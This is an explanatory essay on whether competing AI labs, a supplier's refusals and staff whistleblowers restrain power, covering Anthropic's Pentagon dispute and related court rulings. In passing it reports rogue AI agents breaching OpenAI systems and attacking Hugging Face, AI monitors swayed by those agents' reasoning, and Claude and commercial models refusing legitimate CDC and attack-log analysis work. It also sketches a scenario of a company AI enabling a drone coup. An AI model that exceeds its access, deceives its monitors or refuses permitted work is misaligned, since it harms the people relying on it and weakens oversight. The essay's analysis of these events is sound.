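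Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, said the investigation covered only a small part of what happened. He thought the agents' breach of OpenAI's own systems was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether the company was fixing the problem. OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers and supported publishing their report, which it called an important precedent.

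The investigators depended on OpenAI for access, and they acknowledge in a footnote to their report that their work relies on good relationships with companies. This gives a lab some power over the people who examine it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argues that commercial secrecy does not fully explain the restrictions, because outside experts examine nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also want to protect their intellectual property.

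The investigation also tested, by accident, how well AI can monitor other AI. The researchers had little time to read more than 1,000 very long transcripts, so they analysed them with AI models similar to those in the attack. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed this analysis, which he called "very credulous". A model from a rival lab might have been more sceptical, but it might also have shared the same weaknesses, because labs train their models in similar ways.

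In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to let third-party evaluators work inside the company. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators already inside a company when something goes wrong would have more time than METR's researchers had, and perhaps a better idea of where to look.

Altman's response looks like the race to the top that Hadshar and Davidson describe, since one lab made a promise and its rival quickly did the same. But two promises are weak evidence until evaluators publish something the labs would rather keep quiet. A lab can also send its evaluators away, though that could be embarrassing if a rival still had its own. The head of a single project would face no such comparison.

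Nobody knows how many failures the labs have kept to themselves. Anthropic and Meta also reported smaller incidents with rogue agents in 2026. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, said he could not be sure the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented, because reporting such incidents was voluntary. Rivals benefit when a lab's failures become public, so competition encourages them to expose those failures but can also discourage the lab from reporting them itself.

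### Whether the labs stay close enough

A lab that falls far behind can no longer judge what the leader is doing. In April 2025 Forethought noted that the lead on GPQA Diamond, a test of very hard science questions, had only ever passed between Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Rising costs may further reduce the number of rival labs. Forethought compares frontier AI to a natural monopoly, an industry in which one firm can serve everyone most cheaply, because training a model costs a great deal and serving each extra customer costs little. Hadshar and Davidson accept that costs will favour fewer projects but doubt that only one will remain. If sales bring in more than twice the cost of training, two projects can split the market and both cover their costs. American law also discourages monopolies.

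Automated research could open a gap between labs much faster. The first lab to automate its research might quickly improve its AI, use the better AI to do still more research, and leave its competitors far behind. Forethought warns that the leader could then make a temporary advantage last by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or even sabotaging them.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest rules to limit such a lead. The leading lab might have to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It might also have to sell rivals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of any model trained with less than a tenth of the effective computation used for its best one. Outsiders would oversee how it trained and used its AI. No company has an obvious commercial reason to help its competitors in this way, so the state would probably have to require it. Keeping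 several private labs in competition may therefore depend on a government that is strong enough to restrain the leading lab and willing to leave the others independent.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, offer another way to limit the gap. Hugging Face needed one in July to analyse attack logs. It first gave the logs to leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

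David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science and technology advisers, took this as evidence that safety restrictions put American models at a disadvantage, according to ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026). Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack.

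For state power, it matters more that nobody could take GLM-5.2 away from Hugging Face once the company had downloaded it. In June, Anthropic had disabled Fable and Mythos for its customers because of a government directive. An order to every American lab would not have deleted a Chinese model from a company's own servers. But analysing an attack log is much easier than finding a loyalty that a frontier lab has deliberately hidden, and GLM-5.2's success with the log does not show that open-weight models could find one.

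Restricted release affects rival labs less than everyone else. If each lab limits its best hacking model to a few approved users, the public loses access, but each lab can still use its own model to defend itself and to examine others' work. Several labs could monitor each other while courts, newspapers and opposition parties fell behind all of them.

The labs also share some suppliers and customers. Besides relying on Nvidia, several rent computing power from large cloud companies, and several sell to the US government. Pressure on Nvidia or a major cloud provider could reach many labs at once, and a secrecy rule in a defence contract could bind every lab that signed it. Such ties could produce the shared silence that cut the chance of exposure to 38 percent in the example.

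### The case for fewer labs

The argument for a merger is that each extra lab brings its own dangers. Hadshar and Davidson compare one project with several on four issues, and they think the direction of the effect is clear on only two.

| Issue | Likely effect of merging the labs | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Racing among Western labs | Less racing | Regulation might slow several labs without a merger |
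| Racing with China | Unclear | Both countries might speed up |
| Theft of models | Unclear | One project would be better protected but more tempting to attack |
| Concentration of power | More concentrated | Good rules might limit the increase, if the project kept to them |

A lab that fears losing its lead has a reason to cut safety testing short. It may also be unwilling to pause when AI approaches superhuman ability, which is when Hadshar and Davidson think a pause would be most valuable. A merger would remove the domestic competitor, but regulation might have much of the same effect.

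Hadshar and Davidson think that, on balance, a merger would probably intensify the race with China. Pooling American chips could give the United States a larger lead and therefore more time to be careful later, but bureaucracy and a loss of innovation could slow the American project. China might respond by merging its own projects, and an American government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it politically harder to pause.

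Even without a race, every additional lab adds another chance of catastrophe if each lab might build an AI system that escapes human control and a single such system could do irreversible harm. The same reasoning applies to abuse by a lab's leaders.

One reply is that more labs also make more attempts at AI safety. A lab that found a reliable and affordable method could share it, and the others could no longer claim that safety was impractical. This works only if the discovery comes in time and the other labs adopt it. The reply is more convincing while failures are recoverable than when a single failure could be final.

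Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, and say many people put it higher. They also acknowledge that this danger, or the spread of weapons that could end civilisation, might outweigh the danger of concentrated power. People who agree about how rivals check each other can therefore reasonably disagree about a merger.

Having several labs weakens security because a foreign spy needs to steal a frontier model from only one of them. If the spy had a 30 percent chance against each of four labs, and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 76 percent. By the same calculation, having four labs makes it more likely that at least one exposes misuse. A merged project would have fewer security systems to defend, more money to spend on them and probably the government's best protection.

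A merger could also change a spy's chances of success. A single project would be a more valuable target, so foreign governments might attack it earlier and try harder. If it grew larger than all the separate labs together, it could have more buildings and employees to protect. Hadshar and Davidson also see no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several labs or require them to meet high standards, though they say they are not security experts. They think a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves than China, which has the resources and motive to keep trying.

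The security objection is strongest if the government can protect only one site well enough to resist a major state. In that case, having four labs might let an adversary steal the capability that their rivalry was supposed to keep out of one leader's hands. If the government can protect four sites almost as well as one, most of the objection disappears.

Rivalry between private labs may also end with one company winning. In a scenario from Forethought, a company's AI takes over AI development, then the company's other work, and replaces all its employees. The company makes years of technical progress in months, raises trillions of dollars, and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of tiny drones, which neutralise key military and government officials. The chief executive then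 becomes acting head of state.

The company's factories have ordinary commercial uses until the crisis, so a rival that saw them might find nothing to report. By the time the government acts, the company's lead is too great.

Those who favour keeping frontier AI in competing private firms can reply that the scenario describes what happens after that competition has failed. Rivals with similar AI could help the government understand what the factories could make, and could design defences against the drones. A state takeover would also leave one organisation in control of the strongest AI, and that organisation would already have an army.

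But private ownership does not guarantee that the rivals remain. The company in the scenario pulls ahead through ordinary business success and faster research, and it does not need to break the law until the end. To stop it, the government would have to limit its lead while the other labs could still catch up, and oversee general-purpose factories that could quickly switch to making weapons. Forethought recommends such oversight for any factory that could make weapons capable of supporting a coup, whatever its owners intend.

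## A supplier's power to refuse

A lab that owns its models can refuse to sell the government what it wants. Anthropic did so in early 2026, when it refused to let the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its model Claude without restrictions. This dispute is the fullest test so far of whether a private lab's refusal can restrain the executive. The most detailed account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out undisputed facts.

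### Two limits on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's usage policy let the Pentagon use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The policy prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

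Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the limits in the policy. However, Claude's training could sometimes lead it to refuse a user's request. In 2025 a commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. It said Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If Anthropic is right about surveillance, a promise to obey the law would protect Americans less than it appears to.

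On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so Anthropic's rivals faced the same demand. On 24 February he met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said many other Pentagon vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

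Hegseth threatened to have the Pentagon either designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and the second that the military needed it.

The Defense Production Act was a greater threat to a lab's independence than losing a customer, because a company under compulsion can no longer refuse. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Act, so the courts did not have to decide whether it can force a lab to drop a usage policy.

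Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The blacklist

The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military business.

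Hegseth did not sign the formal determination until 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That same morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, emailed him that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Michael had also written the only analysis behind the designation, a four-page memo dated three days after Hegseth's announcement. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, and he complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic gave the court evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government stopped relying on Michael's warning.

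As a fallback, the government argued that a future version of Claude might contain a hidden change that its tests would miss. Critics of nationalization have a similar fear, that the head of a state project could build a secret loyalty into a model. The government's concern is reasonable in principle, but it conceded that Claude posed no more of this risk than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

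### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March while she considered the case. The administration reportedly complied and let employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*.

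The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was less willing to intervene. On 8 April, while the United States was fighting Iran, it declined to suspend the designation under the other law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping judges out of decisions about the military's AI supply during a war.

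The courts' final rulings also went in opposite directions.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile intent | Required | Not required |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Failure to give notice first | Violated due process | Harmless error |
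| Outcome | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Exclusion from Pentagon contracts lawful |

In 2010, Congress passed the law at issue in Lin's case because it feared attacks on military systems through global supply chains. The law covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary must find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Simply not buying Claude would have been a less intrusive measure, and the record did not show that the Pentagon had considered any.

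Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. She relied partly on timing, since the penalties came the day after Amodei's public statement, and partly on Hegseth's accusation that the company had shown "a master class in arrogance". The government's other conduct did not suggest that it really feared sabotage. It had threatened to compel Anthropic's services, it kept negotiating after the designation, and by April it was discussing how to use Mythos.

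Lin's order leaves the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers. It could have declined to renew Anthropic's contract and bought from another company. The illegal steps were the government-wide ban on Anthropic and the boycott that reached its private customers.

The D.C. Circuit read its law much more broadly. That law covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic's petition for rehearing, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, quotes the majority as taking this to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, a supplier's motives make no difference, and training Claude to avoid certain tasks could count as manipulation even if Anthropic never touched the model again. Lawyers writing on Mondaq conclude that ordinary safety guardrails and contractual limits on use could now justify excluding a supplier.

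The wording of the laws explains why only one required an adversary, but not why the courts disagreed about motive, since both were looking at the same events. Lin thought the government wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising it in public. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the government was reacting to the refusal itself. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports that the court's April order had already called the refusal the impetus for the designation.

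For other labs, the right to criticise the Pentagon is therefore better protected than the ability to refuse its terms and stay in its supply chain. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling is narrower than Hegseth's original ban. According to Mondaq, a defence contractor may still use Claude for work unrelated to its Pentagon contracts.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, had asked whether a court could second-guess Hegseth about such an unpredictable technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, had been scathing about his decision.

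On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

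Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive. But Lotshaw (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case* that the same court has since declined to revisit a ruling that let the administration expand fast-track deportations.

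The California case may not be over either. The government was expected to appeal Lin's August ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. An earlier appeal against her temporary order had been on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### What the other labs agreed to

Anthropic's rivals did not join its refusal. In the days before Hegseth's deadline, xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work. OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic.

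Altman said OpenAI's agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. These terms sounded close to those the Pentagon had just rejected from Anthropic. But the contract language OpenAI published allowed use for all lawful purposes and based its limits largely on existing law and Pentagon policy. After criticism, OpenAI added a sentence in early March ruling out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

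Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April that allowed its AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement stated that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gave Google no right to veto lawful operations.

The main difference between these terms and Anthropic's was who would decide what the limits meant. Amodei told his employees that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". He had an obvious interest in saying so, and OpenAI could reply that a company might have more influence inside the system than outside it. Nobody outside the government can tell which view is right without knowing how the government has used the models.

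Rivals therefore made Anthropic's refusal much less of an obstacle for the Pentagon. A single refusal does little to stop an official who needs only one willing lab, as the arithmetic for four labs suggested. The other labs also stood to gain from Anthropic's trouble. One Anthropic partner switched from Claude to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

Technology trade associations filed briefs supporting Anthropic in court, as did employees of OpenAI and Google in their personal capacities. OpenAI itself said that the government should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Other companies had good reason to worry that they might be next, but opposing the penalty required them to give up far less than turning down the contract.

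However, the Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately. It used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after talks broke down, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It also insisted that Anthropic provide six more months of service, although it had just called the company a threat to national security. Anthropic's bargaining power came from the time the Pentagon would need to switch to a rival, and it shrank with each new agreement the Pentagon made with one.

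A lab with no rivals would have had much more bargaining power. But the Pentagon would have had a stronger reason to compel the lab under the Defense Production Act, because it would have had no other supplier. Having several labs may protect each one from being compelled, while also making its refusal easier to ignore.

### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic's refusal publicised a demand that might otherwise have stayed in contract negotiations. It also delayed the government. Judge Lin issued a temporary order 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a court. The order blocked the wider bans for months before her final ruling.

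The lawsuit forced officials to explain themselves. It made Michael's memo and emails public and showed how little analysis the Pentagon had done. When asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment, the government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no. If a state laboratory had given in privately, there would be no such record.

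Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from acquiring advanced AI for all lawful uses. Neither ruling prevents the Pentagon from trying another company's model for the two uses that Anthropic objected to. It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon ever intended to use Claude for them.

The hostility continued after the refusal. On 20 November Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. That complaint does not match the undisputed facts in Lin's order, where only the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare remained in dispute.

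Refusing was expensive for Anthropic but did not ruin it. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about the government's actions. The company estimated that the full ban would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by at least half, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Lin's temporary order prevented much of this loss. In November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller lab might not have survived long enough to benefit from a court ruling.

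### Qwest and Yahoo

American telephone and internet companies faced similar choices after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, wanted companies to provide records of Americans' telephone calls without court orders. In May 2006 USA Today reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had supplied the records and that Qwest had refused because its lawyers doubted the request was legal. Verizon and BellSouth disputed parts of this account.

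Qwest's refusal only partly protected its customers, because their calls to another company's customers could appear in that company's records. It also did not alert the public, because the request was secret and newspapers revealed it only years later. Qwest's former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, later alleged that the NSA had punished the company by withholding contracts. Nobody has proved this claim, which he made while defending himself against insider trading charges of which a jury convicted him.

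Yahoo went to court to fight orders issued under a 2007 law, which let officials make companies hand over the communications of foreign targets without a warrant for each person. It argued that the orders violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears such cases in secret, ruled against Yahoo in 2008, and the government sought fines of $250,000 a day if the company did not comply. Yahoo gave in, appealed and lost again. A censored version of the appeal ruling came out in January 2009 but did not name Yahoo, whose role became public only in 2013.

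Congress meanwhile removed much of the risk of cooperating. Customers had filed dozens of lawsuits against telephone companies for helping the NSA. In July 2008 Congress gave the companies immunity for past assistance, and courts dismissed the suits. Yahoo, by contrast, had faced heavy fines for resisting.

In all three disputes, the government got most of what it wanted, either from willing competitors or through a court order. The disputes differed most in their secrecy. Anthropic could tell the public about the Pentagon's demand within days and argue its case in open court, because the dispute concerned a contract and the government had not made it secret. If officials had presented their demand as a classified order, Anthropic's experience might have been closer to Yahoo's.

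Classification would probably cover most of a state AI project's work. Engineers or managers could still object, but only people with security clearances might know. Private ownership alone does not solve this problem, as Yahoo's experience shows. It helps most when the company is also free to speak.

### Should a vendor decide?

The government mainly objects to Anthropic's conduct on democratic grounds, because voters elect the president, not Amodei, to command the armed forces. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, said authority over the military belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the Department of War, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

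Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a narrower argument. He writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, and filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier the military depends on cannot also keep control over lawful uses of its product, because commanders would not know whether the product would work when they needed it.

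One disputed incident illustrates the risk of a supplier's power to refuse. Michael says that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Commanders under attack could not reasonably wait for a vendor to answer the phone. Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond its usage policy, and she interpreted the call as an offer to make exceptions. Even so, clear exceptions written into the contract would have been safer than a promise to discuss them during a crisis.

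The democratic objection is much weaker against a simple refusal to sell. Anthropic offered to leave and help with the transition, which would have let the Pentagon do anything the law allowed with another supplier's AI. The President's election gives him authority over the army, but not a right to every company's labour on his terms. Congress, which is also elected, could require or forbid these uses by law.

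The objection also does not show that the state needs to own the labs. As long as several companies accept "all lawful uses", the Pentagon can get around one vendor's refusal by switching to another. The case for compulsion or ownership would be stronger if every capable lab refused and the country faced an attack it could not otherwise resist.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has a different reason to worry about relying on companies. It supported Anthropic in court alongside the Cato Institute and others in its *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), but it also objects that people's privacy should not depend on a company's decisions. Anthropic could change its policy at any time, and a customer has no say in which restrictions its leaders trade away.

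The dispute supports EFF's point. Anthropic had already dropped most of its restrictions during the negotiations, and its rivals accepted looser terms within days or weeks. Its policy also protected only Americans from mass surveillance. A refusal can still be useful, since a company may be able to act long before Congress does. But at best it gives Congress time to pass a law that would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used.

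### If Anthropic had been an agency

Suppose Claude's developers had worked for an executive branch agency. Its director could have raised the same concerns with Hegseth or an inspector general, asked government lawyers for an opinion, or resigned. These steps might have worked, especially if Hegseth had wanted to avoid a public argument.

The director could not have taken the model elsewhere or kept the agency running on money from other customers. The President could usually have replaced the director with someone who agreed with him. The agency probably could not have sued on its own either, because the Justice Department represents most agencies in court. Its staff would also have had weaker rights to speak because, as Lin explains, courts let the government restrict its employees' speech in ways it could not restrict the general public's.

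The reaction to Trump's announcement on 27 February suggests how quickly an agency might have obeyed. The agency that runs the government's shared AI platform said the same day that it stood with the President and was suspending Anthropic's models. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately. State Department officials were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP", "per POTUS". A few agencies took no relevant action, and an order to stop using one supplier's software is much easier to follow than an order that staff think is dangerous.

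The Pentagon's internal procedures did not slow Hegseth down either. Its rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence before any designation under the 2010 law, but the whole case rested on a memo from Michael, who held a different post and had been negotiating the contract. The Pentagon admitted procedural errors in court, but only after Anthropic sued.

An agency would have had one important advantage over Anthropic, because it could have known what the military was doing with Claude. Anthropic's usage policy forbade the Pentagon to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, but the company could not read the Pentagon's prompts and had to trust it to comply. An official with access to those prompts could have discovered a violation that the company would have missed, though the official's superiors would have controlled what happened to the evidence.

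## Staff who leave, refuse or report

Anthropic's leaders decided to turn the Pentagon down. The researchers and engineers who build frontier models can also refuse, and they often learn of a problem before anyone else. What they can do about it depends on who else would hire them and what happens to them if they report it.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation that is going wrong by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining and trying to change it, which he called voice. Managers pay more attention to complaints from people who could easily leave.

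Staff at frontier labs can put pressure on their employers by leaving, because few people can do the work and competitors are eager to hire them. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI smarter than humans, resigned and said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Anthropic hired him within two weeks. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic in 2021, so departing staff have also created a serious competitor.

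If one project employed everyone who worked on frontier AI, a researcher who resigned would have to go abroad or give up the work. The project would lose an expert without a competitor gaining one. A private monopoly would have the same hold over its staff. A government that owned several labs might let them compete for researchers, but someone who lost a security clearance at one probably couldn't work at any of them.

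Hirschman also noticed that leaving doesn't always let people escape the harm. A customer who stops buying a bad car is rid of it, but a researcher who leaves a dangerous AI project still has to live with what it builds, which is a reason to stay and argue. Easy exit can also weaken criticism inside the project, because the sharpest critics may be the first to go.

### What staff protests have achieved

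In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used Google's AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. The Pentagon turned to other suppliers, including the data analysis company Palantir, which took over much of the work and in 2024 won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million. The employees had changed only Google's conduct, and the change did not last. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google removed the weapons pledge from its website in February 2025.

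OpenAI's staff won a much bigger victory in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to join Microsoft, which had offered to hire them all. Altman returned within the week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The employees also had money at stake, because a planned share sale valued the company at about $86 billion. Employees restrain a chief executive only when they disagree with him, and in this case they defeated a check on him, the board's power to dismiss him.

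The next dispute at OpenAI was about the right to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

In June 2024, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former lab employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Six of them signed anonymously, according to The Hill. They asked the labs to stop banning criticism about risk and to support open debate. The letter did not bind any lab, but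 a 2025 California law now requires the largest labs to give some staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally.

Google's employees tried again in April 2026, when the company was negotiating to put its Gemini models on the Pentagon's classified networks. In a letter, more than 600 of them asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that more than 20 of the signatories were directors or vice presidents. They argued that AI systems "can centralize power", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). They also warned that harmful uses could happen without their knowledge, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*.

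Google signed the deal anyway and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. The letter had about a thousand signatures by early May. Current and former employees gave Nolan several reasons for having less influence than in 2018. Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made organising harder, and layoffs had weakened workers across the industry. Some staff did not know about the letter. Google could also point to its rivals' similar contracts and to Anthropic's blacklisting.

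OpenAI conceded more over its own Pentagon agreement. Employees protested, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman then apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and renegotiated parts of it. OpenAI added a sentence about domestic surveillance in March, after this pressure, although customers may have influenced the company as much as staff did. The contract still allowed all lawful uses.

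In a later letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. A copy of the signature list made that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The letter was not really a protest. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

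The letter is therefore little evidence of whether employees can restrain a leader who disagrees with them. It may have made lab heads more comfortable calling for a slowdown in September. President Trump dismissed those calls within days and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

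Also in September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He said he left partly because the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) credits him with adding to the alarm in Washington, where senators were debating whether developers should have to prove that they take reasonable precautions. He resigned two months after the attack on Hugging Face and days before the chief executives' appeals, so nobody can say how much of the alarm he caused.

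### Working under a security clearance

A state AI project would probably require security clearances for anyone who worked closely with its models. Before granting a clearance, an agency investigates the person's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. It can later revoke the clearance, and an employee whose job requires one then usually loses the job.

Courts rarely second-guess security clearance decisions. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Navy had refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, and then dismissed him because his job required one. The Supreme Court ruled that the board that hears civil servants' appeals could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether it was right to refuse the clearance. Lower courts have often applied the ruling even when employees say the real motive was discrimination or retaliation.

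This deference has limits. In another 1988 case, *Webster v. Doe*, the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee argue that the agency had violated his constitutional rights. A later law forbids agencies to revoke a clearance as punishment for a lawful disclosure, but employees generally must appeal within the executive branch. At a state AI project, officials who answer to the person the employee accused could therefore make the final decision.

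The obligations continue after an employee leaves. Many people with access to intelligence secrets promise to submit anything they write about their work for government approval, a process called prepublication review. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, did not get that approval before publishing a book in 1977 about the agency's conduct during the fall of Saigon. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still made him hand over all his profits from it. A researcher who left a state AI project under similar terms would need approval to publish even unclassified criticism of it.

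Staff can also be imprisoned under the Espionage Act of 1917, which makes it a crime to give national defence information to anyone not entitled to receive it and carries a sentence of up to ten years for each offence. Prosecutors don't have to prove that a leaker wanted to help a foreign country, and the Act provides no defence for someone who acted in the public interest.

A 1998 law lets intelligence staff report an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of law in an intelligence programme, to Congress through an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the concern is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. A disagreement about policy does not qualify, so an AI researcher who thought a lawful programme was reckless might not be able to use this process.

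An intelligence officer used this procedure in August 2019 to report that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible. The acting Director of National Intelligence at first withheld it from the committees, but the inspector general told them about it, and they received it the following month. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. Trump dismissed the inspector general that April. The case shows that someone inside the state can lawfully expose a president, but that much can depend on one official whom the president can remove.

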